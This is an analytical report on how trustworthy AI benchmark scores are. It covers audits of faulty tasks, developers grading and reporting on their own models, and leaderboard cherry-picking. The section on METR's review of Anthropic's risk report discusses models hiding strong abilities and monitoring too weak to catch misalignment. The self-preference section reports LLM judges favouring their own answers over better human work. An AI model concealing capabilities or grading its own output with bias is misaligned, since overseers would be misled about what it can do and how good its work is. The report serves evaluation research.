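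Both benchmarks almost certainly have many faulty tasks. The exact rates are harder to trust because they depend on hundreds of judgments, not all of which outsiders can inspect. OpenAI released every rating in 2024, but it published its July 2026 findings without a verdict for each task.

### FrontierMath, corrected by its maintainer

Epoch AI, which maintains the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, audited its own work in the same year. The benchmark had 350 problems, 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. In an earlier article, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported knowing of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the true rate.

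That estimate was far too low. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. A corrected version came out on June 12, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* includes a changelog.

| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
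| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI therefore changed or removed 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. Unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, this is a share of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI repaired most of the faulty problems instead of dropping them, so it could retest models on nearly the same set. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the corrections, while their ranking stayed similar.

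A maintainer has conflicts of interest too. It has a reason to play down errors because its reputation depends on the benchmark, and in this case OpenAI paid for the work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and can see the statements and solutions of all but 50.

Epoch AI has looked for signs that this access helps OpenAI's models. When it published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, though with so few solutions withheld, the comparison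 could have detected only a large advantage. OpenAI funded the benchmark, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first in both parts of the corrected version.

Epoch AI also keeps the old version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, online with a record of earlier repairs. An entry from January 2026 covers two faulty problems. One had an error in its grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers. The other had an error in its statement, so Epoch AI reran every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. The entry lists the models whose answers were right after each repair. Outsiders can follow what happened to a score, but they can't check most of the corrections because only 12 problems are public.

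### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would report

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed,
- which unstated details the tests require,
- what the maintainers did to limit leaks,
- how much uncertainty remains, and
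- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

Readers would have learned from an entry on SWE-bench Verified's pylint-4551 task that a solution needs a function called `get_annotation`. Ganhotra faults OpenAI for retiring one benchmark and withdrawing its support for another without leaving such a record for either.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' private tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement reports a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal coding benchmark, but gives no scores for rivals. Ganhotra notes that it also gives no information about what the benchmark contains or who checked it. Even for public benchmarks, a warning may appear only in a footnote, as in Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7, where the company reports that its screens for memorization flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

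The choice of which tasks to remove can itself raise the second score or favour one company. A trail should therefore record who chose the cleaner subset and how, and ideally include scores on a random sample of reviewed tasks.

Publishing audit details is hardest for private benchmarks, because a list of unstated requirements would reveal parts of the answers. A maintainer could instead publish a verdict and fault type for each numbered task without its text, and let an outside reviewer check a sample under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI could publish more for SWE-bench Pro, because the 731 tasks are already public and OpenAI has a verdict on each of the 286 tasks its filter flagged.

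## Developers reporting and grading their own models

Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they announce a new model. The company has chosen the benchmarks, run the tests and decided which results to release, and one of its own models may have graded the answers. Each step lets the company favour its own model, intentionally or not. How much this matters depends partly on how often others repeat the tests.

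### Who reports the scores

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines how people report benchmark scores. The project merged published results from 30 organizations into one database, which in June 2026 held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Anka Reuel also led the BetterBench audit, which examined how people build benchmarks.

Most of the work is matching names. One source may write "gpt-4", another "gpt-4-0613" and a third "OpenAI GPT-4". The software first splits each record into single results. A record of GPT-4o's scores on a suite of five benchmarks becomes six results, one per benchmark and one for the mean, which the software marks as a summary so it doesn't count as a separate test. The software then lowercases each name, removes punctuation and looks the name up in a table of known aliases. If that fails, it strips a few known suffixes,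 such as those for compressed versions of a model, and tries again. Names that still don't match stay in the database as they are.

Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names by hand and found that the software had handled 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names correctly. If the software files one benchmark under two names, two organizations that ran the same test seem to have run different ones, and the database undercounts independent checks. If it merges two different benchmarks, it can report a disagreement that doesn't exist.

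The software then computes four signals.

| Signal | Question | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone rerun the test? | Flag a result if the record lacks the temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words) or the token limit; agent tests need further fields |
| Completeness | How well do the records describe the benchmark? | Average over 28 fields, each scored from 0 to 1 |
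| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Label it as coming from the developer, a third party or both together |
| Comparability | Do the reported scores agree? | Flag them if (highest − lowest) / range of the metric is above 0.05 |

The comparability rule ignores chance. On a benchmark with 30 questions, a difference of two answers is enough to trigger it.

Under the reproducibility rule, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting. The median completeness was 10.7%, or about three of 28 fields, but this is a poor measure of how well developers document their benchmarks, because many of the fields come from descriptions that another program writes from a benchmark's paper and web pages. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% on completeness, compared with 11% for the rest. The median benchmark therefore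 probably had no description in the database.

Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and that party was usually not the model's developer. Scores reported only by the developer made up 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. OpenAI reported 27 of the 213 results for GPT-5.

The way the database grew explains part of this. A leaderboard that runs 400 models on six benchmarks adds 2,400 pairs with a single outside reporter, while a company's announcement might add 20 pairs. Reuel and colleagues warn that their source is incomplete. Safety results that appear only in a company's system card may be missing from it, so the 0.8% is not evidence that outsiders repeat nearly all safety tests. The subject labels are also rough, because a small Claude model assigned them from the benchmarks' names alone. The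 researchers corrected 17 of them, including one that classified a test of model judges as law.

### Two rates of disagreement

*Evaluation Cards* gives two figures for how often different organizations' scores diverge, 7.2% and 51.9%. Its appendix shows that they have different denominators.

| What the rate counts | Total | Divergent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark with more than one reporting party | about 900 | about 65 | 7.2% |
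| Groups of scores from several organizations on the same metric | 181 | 94 | 51.9% |

(The first row's counts follow from the published percentages.)

Two scores are comparable only if they use the same metric, such as accuracy. There were only 181 groups of comparable scores, so roughly 700 or more of the 900 pairs must have contained nothing to compare, perhaps because the organizations used different metrics. The 7.2% figure includes those pairs as if their scores agreed. The 51.9% figure is therefore a better estimate of how often comparable scores diverge, although 181 groups is a small and haphazard sample.

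Even that figure doesn't measure how much developers exaggerate, because outside organizations' scores also differ from each other. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-5's scores range from 84.7% to 98.9%, and both extremes come from outside organizations. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the AI company Hugging Face reports 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and the non-profit Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. They may have tested different models, since Llama 3.2 is a family of models with between 1 and 90 billion parameters.

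Reuel and colleagues don't report whether developers tend to score their own models higher than outsiders do. Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA is more direct evidence. Most of the developers' scores closely matched Epoch AI's, but the comparison covers only one benchmark.

### What developers leave out

The database has reports from both the developer and a third party for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' reports contained 0.0% of the basic reproducibility fields, and the third parties' contained 16.6% on average. Both groups tested the same pairs, so the choice of model or benchmark can't explain the gap.

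How results reach the database may explain some of the gap. Common harnesses log their settings, and the database's software can copy them automatically. A developer's score may instead come from a table in an announcement, and a temperature given in a footnote might not be copied. The 0.0% is therefore firm evidence about the database but weaker evidence about the developers' own documents. Third-party records were also incomplete, lacking five of every six settings.

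In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol coded each report separately, a script checked that every passage they quoted was in the text, and a third company's model settled disagreements. Only 8 of the 40 reports included any evaluation by a third party.

The comparisons with rival models were also often weak. In 22 reports, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other documents. If a developer copies a rival's score of 75% and reports 78% for its own model, the gap may come entirely from differences between the two harnesses. In 8 reports, the developers reran the rival models under one set-up, as the French company Mistral did for Mistral 7B.

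Rerunning rival models is fairer than copying their reported scores, but the developer still chooses the set-up. Scores can vary widely with the prompt template, so one that suits the developer's model could unintentionally lower a rival's score sharply.

No human has yet checked the coding, although the two models agreed well on these items, with kappas between 0.73 and 0.88. The sample excludes closed models and the many open models whose documentation doesn't link to a paper. Türkoğlu notes that these open models are the least documented, so his figures may make open models as a whole look better than they are.

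### Reporting on social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied reporting on seven subjects that companies have less reason to advertise: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They read 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. They scored the reporting on each subject from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly).

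Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. (The developers' figure may include some later reports, because the averages given for the original reports alone are 0.77 for universities and lower for every other kind of developer.)

The gap partly results from how the researchers sampled and scored the evaluations. They found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a paper on bias was included because it measured bias, and it didn't get a zero for leaving out carbon emissions. A company's report got a zero for every subject it left out. The figures therefore show that companies often omit these subjects, but not that their evaluations are worse when they run them. The scores also measure only how detailed the reporting is, not whether the evaluation was sound.

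Comparing developers' own reporting over time avoids this problem, because the same method applies throughout. The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Developers reported this information a few years ago, so difficulty alone can't explain why they report less now.

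The researchers also interviewed ten people who work for developers. One said that evaluations tend to run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they don't want to look bad.

### Publishing the best of several attempts

A developer can also mislead readers with scores that are all correctly measured, by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model that are equally good, each with a true score of 80%. Chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the company publishes only the highest, the expected score is

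80 + 1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 82.3.

The factor 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten independent draws from a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50, so the first few extra attempts bring most of the gain. On a fresh test, the winning version's score should fall back to about 80%.

Real versions also differ in ability. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points as well, the highest measured score will on average be 1.54 × √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 3.3 points above the mean. Half of that gap comes from ability, so choosing the top-scoring version is reasonable, but luck still makes its published score about 1.6 points too high. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Versions that answer the same fixed questions have partly shared errors, which makes the overstatement smaller.

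On Chatbot Arena, the errors are closer to independent. Visitors to this leaderboard type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 17 points above should win about 52%.

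In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and made public only the ones they preferred. They counted 10 private versions from Google in early 2025 and 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. They found none from universities.

To test how much this practice could raise a rating, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model. The copies got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model got 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which makes both models and competes on the leaderboard.

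The paper's simulation is the weakest part of its case. In one place the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, and in another at about 50 points for 20 versions. The two figures can't both be right, because more versions should bring a larger gain.

### The operators' reply

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the researchers chose the simulation's variance arbitrarily, and that the variance determines the size of the gain. It also denies having an unstated policy, saying that its rules for testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and that any developer can enter as many versions as the site has room for.

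The operators reply that the 17-point gap between the two identical copies is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. They are correct, since each rating has a margin of roughly 20 points either way. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a company that enters many versions and keeps only the highest-rated one benefits from that noise.

The operators' strongest argument is that the advantage fades. By their analysis, testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and fresh votes then bring the rating back to its true level. This may happen more slowly than they suggest. If the first 3,000 votes stay in the rating, 2,000 unbiased votes reduce the gain to 11 × 3,000 / 5,000 = 6.6 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes 30,000. If a company tested more than ten versions at once, the operators promised to label the rating "provisional" until it has 2,000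 fresh votes. Under these assumptions, more than half of the gain would remain when the label was removed. A gain of 6.6 points changes the chance of winning a contest by only about one percentage point, but models on the leaderboard are close enough for that to change their order.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, criticized an earlier reply by the leaderboard's operators for ignoring the incentive companies have to submit dozens of models if they can withdraw all but the best without publishing the others' scores. When companies do this, readers also lose useful information about how reliably those companies build good models.

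Each privately tested version also collects prompts from real users that the company can train on, an advantage that new votes don't remove. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators object that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not hold for human votes.

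Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time. Even publishing just the number of attempts would help, since a reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can discount it.

### Models that grade their own answers

Many tasks, such as summarizing an article, have no answer key, so a developer may use a language model as the judge. The judge may be grading its own answers or those of a closely related model. A judge's tendency to favor its own output is called self-preference.

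Self-preference bias in LLM judges is hard to measure because a good model's answers are often better, so it should often prefer them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) explains that a judge's preference for its own answer doesn't by itself show whether the answer is better or the judge is biased.

The usual solution is to bring in neutral judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines the bias as

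bias = judge's score for its own answers − neutral score for the same answers.

Suppose a judge model prefers its own answers in 70 of 100 comparisons, while neutral judges prefer them in 60. The neutral judges' verdicts justify 60 of its choices, so its bias is 10 percentage points. By this measure, even reasoning models favored their own answers.

*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) applies the same idea to individual choices. Its experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 summaries of 1,000 articles. When a model picks its own summary, its self-preference counts as legitimate if the neutral judges agree and illegitimate if they prefer the other summary. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and discarded cases where the order changed the verdict. They also checked 283 of the neutral verdicts by hand.

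The method's accuracy depends on its neutral judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the *Beyond the Surface* measurements with a majority vote of three models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and the three mostly agreed. But models trained on similar text may share preferences. If all three favor long, neatly organized answers, they will agree with a judge that favors its own answers of that kind, and the measured bias will be too small.

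Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem of writing style by having models judge selections instead of written text. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. After the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the judges showed a small bias against their own selections.

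The bias returned when selections were labelled. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. A developer can therefore remove one source of bias by hiding authorship from the judge. This may not be enough for essays or code, where a model might recognize its own style.

Epoch AI has compared models' opinions of their own work with human standards. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human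 work.

A model may choose its own chart over a clearer one because it favors its own work, or because it can't tell that the other chart is clearer. Both causes have the same effect for a developer who relies on the model's grades, but hiding who made each chart would fix only the first.

The risk is probably smaller when the judge is given the correct answer, as Gemini was when Hua and colleagues found no favouritism.

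### An outside review of a safety assessment

Developers also assess whether their own models are dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, and concludes that this risk is low. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide and that severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

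METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

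The disagreement over why the risk is low matters. If the reviewers are right that limited capability keeps it low, the risk will grow as models improve, unless safeguards improve too.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all of their conclusions.

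METR had much better access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and the private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models that existed on July 15. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them can't show how much the better access contributed. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review too, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

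### The case for self-evaluation

Both reviews depended on what Anthropic agreed to share. The first argument for letting developers evaluate themselves is that some facts are available only to them. Reuel and colleagues found developers' reports on social impact thin, but they also conclude that only developers can report with authority on where training data came from, what a model cost and who moderated its content. Developers also hold the most direct evidence of contamination, which is the training data itself. Without a company's help, outsiders can't evaluate a model that it uses internally but hasn't released.

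The second argument is that developers know how to get the best performance from their models. Outsiders can easily set an unworkable token limit, as in the failed run of GPT-5.4 on SecEval, or use a harness that suits the model less well than the developer's own. When a test measures a dangerous ability, a score that is too low is the more harmful error because it may lead people to release a model they should have held back.

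A developer can also use its knowledge of its model's best settings to its own advantage, by testing its own model with those settings and its rivals' models with ordinary ones. On a test of dangerous abilities, a high score may delay a release, so the developer has less reason to look for the settings that produce one.

In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose replacing self-reported scores with something like a university entrance exam. Models would answer secret questions in identical sealed environments. Organizers would replace some questions each round, and a network of reviewers would check the questions and enforce the rules. This would prevent developers from publishing only their favourable results or training on the test.

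However, identical test conditions will suit some models better than others, and the organizers may not know how to get the best performance from each. Wohnig and colleagues present the exam as a supplement to open benchmarks. Organizers could let developers submit their own harnesses, provided that the organizers run each harness and publish it with the score. This would keep most of the developer's expertise while preventing the developer from choosing which results to report.

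The argument from access shows that developers need to take part in testing, but not that they alone should run the tests or decide what to publish. Much of what they know about getting good results is easy to share. For example, they can report the temperature and token limit in one line, and an outsider can then at least attempt the same test.

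## What the audits share and how far their findings carry to other domains

The table compares the seven cases. Where a case covered several studies, it gives a main one.

| Case | Object audited | How it was sampled | Judge | Check on the judgment | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BetterBench* | 24 benchmarks | Chosen by hand, mostly popular ones | At least two experts per benchmark | The experts agreed on a joint score | Many well-known benchmarks lack scripts and uncertainty estimates |
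| Auto Benchmark Audit | 34,285 tasks in 168 benchmarks | Benchmarks from company reports and one conference | An AI agent | People reviewed 56 major findings, and three lists of known faults served as tests | Many prominent benchmarks contain seriously faulty tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | Nine agent benchmark set-ups | All the benchmarks on one leaderboard | Two of the authors | They coded separately and agreed on 77% of codes | Answers or hidden test information leaked through the software of four set-ups |
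| Zarzecki and colleagues | Three contamination detectors | 25 models with known or partly known training data | Records of the training data | The records are weaker for the medical and Polish models | The detectors are often wrong, even on open models |
| Hua and colleagues | Seven models' scores on six datasets | Well-known datasets, with 12 prompt templates each | An AI judge | Three students marked a sample by hand | Rigid scoring causes much of the measured format sensitivity |
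| OpenAI | Two coding benchmarks | 138 tasks that o3 often failed, and 286 that a filter flagged | Engineers and AI agents | A second team or a second review | Both benchmarks contain many faulty tasks |
| *Evaluation Cards* | About 102,000 published scores | Whatever 30 organizations had published | Software with fixed rules | People checked samples of 200 names | Few scores in the database come with the settings needed to repeat them |

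Most of the cases involved faulty scorers. OpenAI, Hua and colleagues, the AI auditor and the experts who repaired CVE-Bench all found scorers that rejected correct answers or accepted wrong ones. The judges also made mistakes or disagreed often enough to change a headline figure wherever someone measured their performance.

No team drew a random sample of the benchmarks in use, and the seven cases overlap. Four include SWE-bench Verified or a subset of it, at least three include GSM8K, and Anka Reuel co-led two of the audits. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about benchmarks in general than seven independent samples would be.

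Their percentages can't be compared either, because they measure different things. The AI auditor's 25.7% is a share of tasks, OpenAI's 59.4% is a share of tasks chosen for being hard, and the 96.5% in *Evaluation Cards* is the share of results that lack a setting.

### Three claims about other domains

Suppose an auditor finds that scorers for coding benchmarks often reject correct answers, and wants to draw a conclusion about medical benchmarks. The auditor could make three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

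| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The fault exists in many domains | A confirmed example from each domain |
| The fault is equally common in them | A random sample from each domain, one definition of the fault, and a measure of the auditor's accuracy in each domain |
| The fault has the same cause or effect in them | An experiment in each domain that changes the suspected cause and measures what happens to the scores |

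Even the claim that a fault exists can lack support, as with the AI auditor's unchecked findings in safety and medicine.

### Data leakage in 17 scientific fields

The best-known evidence that the same fault occurs in many domains comes from outside AI benchmarking. Researchers in many sciences train a model to predict something, such as a disease or a war, and treat its accuracy as a scientific finding. Data leakage makes that accuracy look too high. Leakage is a false link between the model's inputs and the right answers, created by how researchers collected or prepared the data, and it would not help the model with new cases.

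Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews in which researchers had documented such errors in their own fields, 17 in all, including radiology, genomics and software engineering. They sorted leakage into eight types. Kapoor later led the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* study.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Researchers test a model on its own training data |
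| Joint preparation | They add copies of rare cases before splitting the data into training and test sets |
| Joint choice of inputs | They use the whole dataset to find out which variables predict best |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether a patient takes drugs for it |
| Temporal leakage | A model that forecasts events trains on data from after the test period |
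| Dependent samples | Images of the same patient are in both sets |
| Biased test sample | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

Duplicates and temporal leakage closely resemble direct and temporal contamination in language models.

The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), covers 22 reviews from the same number of fields as the earlier version and counts 294 affected papers. Every review found leakage. This is good evidence that leakage exists in many fields, since one sound example from each is enough to show that.

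Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars, to see whether its conclusions held after they corrected the errors. From the 124 papers they found, they kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested the model on separate data, and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models, such as random forests, did better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors only in those four.

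In one of the four papers, the researchers filled in missing values in the training and test data together, which let information pass between the two. In two others, they misused a dataset with filled-in values, and in the last, they used stand-ins for civil war as inputs. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three papers, and in the other their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

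If the errors were unrelated to the papers' claims, the chance that the four faulty papers would be exactly those four is 1 in 495. Leakage probably produced the impressive results. If so, researchers who pay most attention to the most impressive results in their field will be focusing on the faulty ones.

Nine of the 12 papers also compared models without any significance test or estimate of uncertainty, a weakness that is common in AI benchmarking. One of the nine tested its models on data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. It reported an AUC of 0.85, but the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

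### Why a list of known errors gives no rate

Leakage affected a third of the 12 civil-war papers, but this isn't the rate for the field. Researchers who share all their code may be more careful than those who don't, and nobody checked the other papers in the same way.

The 17-field survey can't give a rate either, because Kapoor and Narayanan, like Eriksson and colleagues in their review of benchmark criticisms, searched for papers that reported problems. They describe their total as a lower bound, not the result of a coherent sample. Fields use different names for the same error, which makes a systematic search difficult, and most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

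A lower bound also holds only if every paper in the count has the fault. The total fell from 329 papers in 2022 to 294 in the journal version, although the number of reviews rose. The total probably fell because two of the reviews were counted differently. The 2022 version counted all 62 papers from a radiology review and all 30 from a computer security review, while the later list counts 16 and 22, respectively.

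That list is on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* website. In May 2024 it had 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. For 21 of these reviews, the list doesn't give the number of papers examined, so readers can't calculate the share affected even within the review. The other 20 reviews covered 1,014 papers and found problems in 560 of them, or 55%.

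The 55% depends heavily on which reviews exist. One review of legal research supplies 156 of the 560 papers. Four reviews of medical research found problems in 20%, 38%, 42% and 88% of the papers they examined. Because the rates differ so much within one field, we can infer little about how common leakage is from the field alone.

Later work also addresses prevention. Lyon (2024) reports in *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it* that 19 researchers have recommended 32 practices for research that uses machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier proposed a form with 21 questions about possible leakage, and found it would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers. Outsiders can't verify the answers on such a form without the code and data. To find out how common leakage is, someone would have to draw papers at random from each field and check their code.

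### Predicting the fault rate in a tenth domain

The audit of 168 benchmarks is better suited to testing whether faults are equally common across domains, because one auditor applied the same definition in nine domains. The reported rates range from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety, with an unweighted mean of 26.4% and a standard deviation of 11.6 percentage points.

Suppose someone wants to predict the rate in a tenth domain, such as agriculture, from these nine. The usual formula for a 95% prediction interval is

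mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of domains, and t is 2.31 for nine domains. This gives 26.4 ± 28, or about 0 to 55%. (The lower end is slightly below zero, which is impossible for a rate.) The nine domains together therefore say little more than that the rate in agriculture is probably below 55%.

A confidence interval for the mean, 26.4 ± 8.9, is much narrower because it reflects only the uncertainty in the average over many domains. The prediction interval also allows for how far one domain can lie from that average.

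The prediction interval rests on several assumptions:

- The new domain resembles a random draw from the same pool as the nine. Wang and colleagues did not choose their domains that way, and they left out benchmarks with subjective grading.
- Rates follow a normal distribution across domains, which nobody can confirm from nine values. Using the logarithm of the odds instead keeps the interval above zero and gives about 7% to 59%.
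- The AI auditor is as accurate in the new domain as in the others. The interval is for the rate the auditor would report, which may be far from the true rate.
- Each domain's rate deserves equal weight, although one comes from 37 benchmarks and two come from only eight.

The nine rates also overstate the differences between domains, because each depends on which benchmarks the auditor examined. Within safety, the rate for a single benchmark ranged from 3% to 99%. If rates within a domain typically have a standard deviation of 30 points, the choice of benchmarks alone would give the nine domain rates a standard deviation of about 8 points. The observed standard deviation is 11.6 points, so the domains probably do differ.

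Auditing more domains would not help much. Even with an unlimited number of domains, the interval would be about 4% to 49% if the mean and spread stayed the same. Auditing the new domain itself is far more efficient. If 26% of 100 randomly chosen tasks were faulty, the 95% interval would be about 17% to 35%. At 60 cents per task, the AI auditor would cost about $60. A person would still have to check some of its findings, and the tasks would have to come from many benchmarks to represent the whole domain.

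### The same fault with different causes and effects

Two domains can have the same fault at the same rate for different reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that organizers of prediction contests prevent much leakage by withholding the test data, whereas a scientist usually has the entire dataset while building the model. With language models, outsiders may write the test, but the developer's web crawl can still collect it. A remedy that works in one setting may therefore not work in another.

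Experiments can reveal differences between domains. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, for example, the scorer caused most of the sensitivity to wording on graph questions but very little on molecule and music questions.

### A factor model of construct validity

Faults in two domains can have comparable effects only if we know what the scores in each domain measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, approaches this with factor analysis, which psychologists use to study intelligence and personality. The method looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Its basic equation is

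x = Lf + e.

For one model, x is the list of its benchmark scores and f is the list of its hidden abilities, called factors. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark is linked to each factor. The errors, e, contain whatever is specific to one benchmark, such as a confusing instruction.

If two mathematics benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, they should have clearly positive loadings on the same factor, which is called convergent validity. A geography benchmark should have a lower loading on that factor, which is called discriminant validity. Without discriminant validity, the factor might just be a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

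If benchmark scores are standardized and depend on a single factor with uncorrelated errors, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings on that factor. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, and a geography benchmark has a loading of 0.2. The two mathematics benchmarks then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the first mathematics benchmark correlates with the geography benchmark at 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

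The model handles a fault in one benchmark well. A few wrong answer keys add to that benchmark's error and weaken its correlation with the others. A fault that several benchmarks share is more dangerous. Suppose the two mathematics benchmarks have loadings of only 0.5, but both use a scorer that fails the same models for their formatting, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The correlation between their scores is then

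0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.70,

where 0.75 is the share of each benchmark's variance that comes from error. This is almost the same as the 0.72 in the sound case, and a researcher could mistake the shared fault for a shared ability. To tell them apart, researchers would need benchmarks that test the same ability in different formats, and different abilities in the same format.

Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. All 19 were multiple-choice and ran under the same harness, so the data can't show whether the factors carry over to other formats or to domains such as coding and safety.

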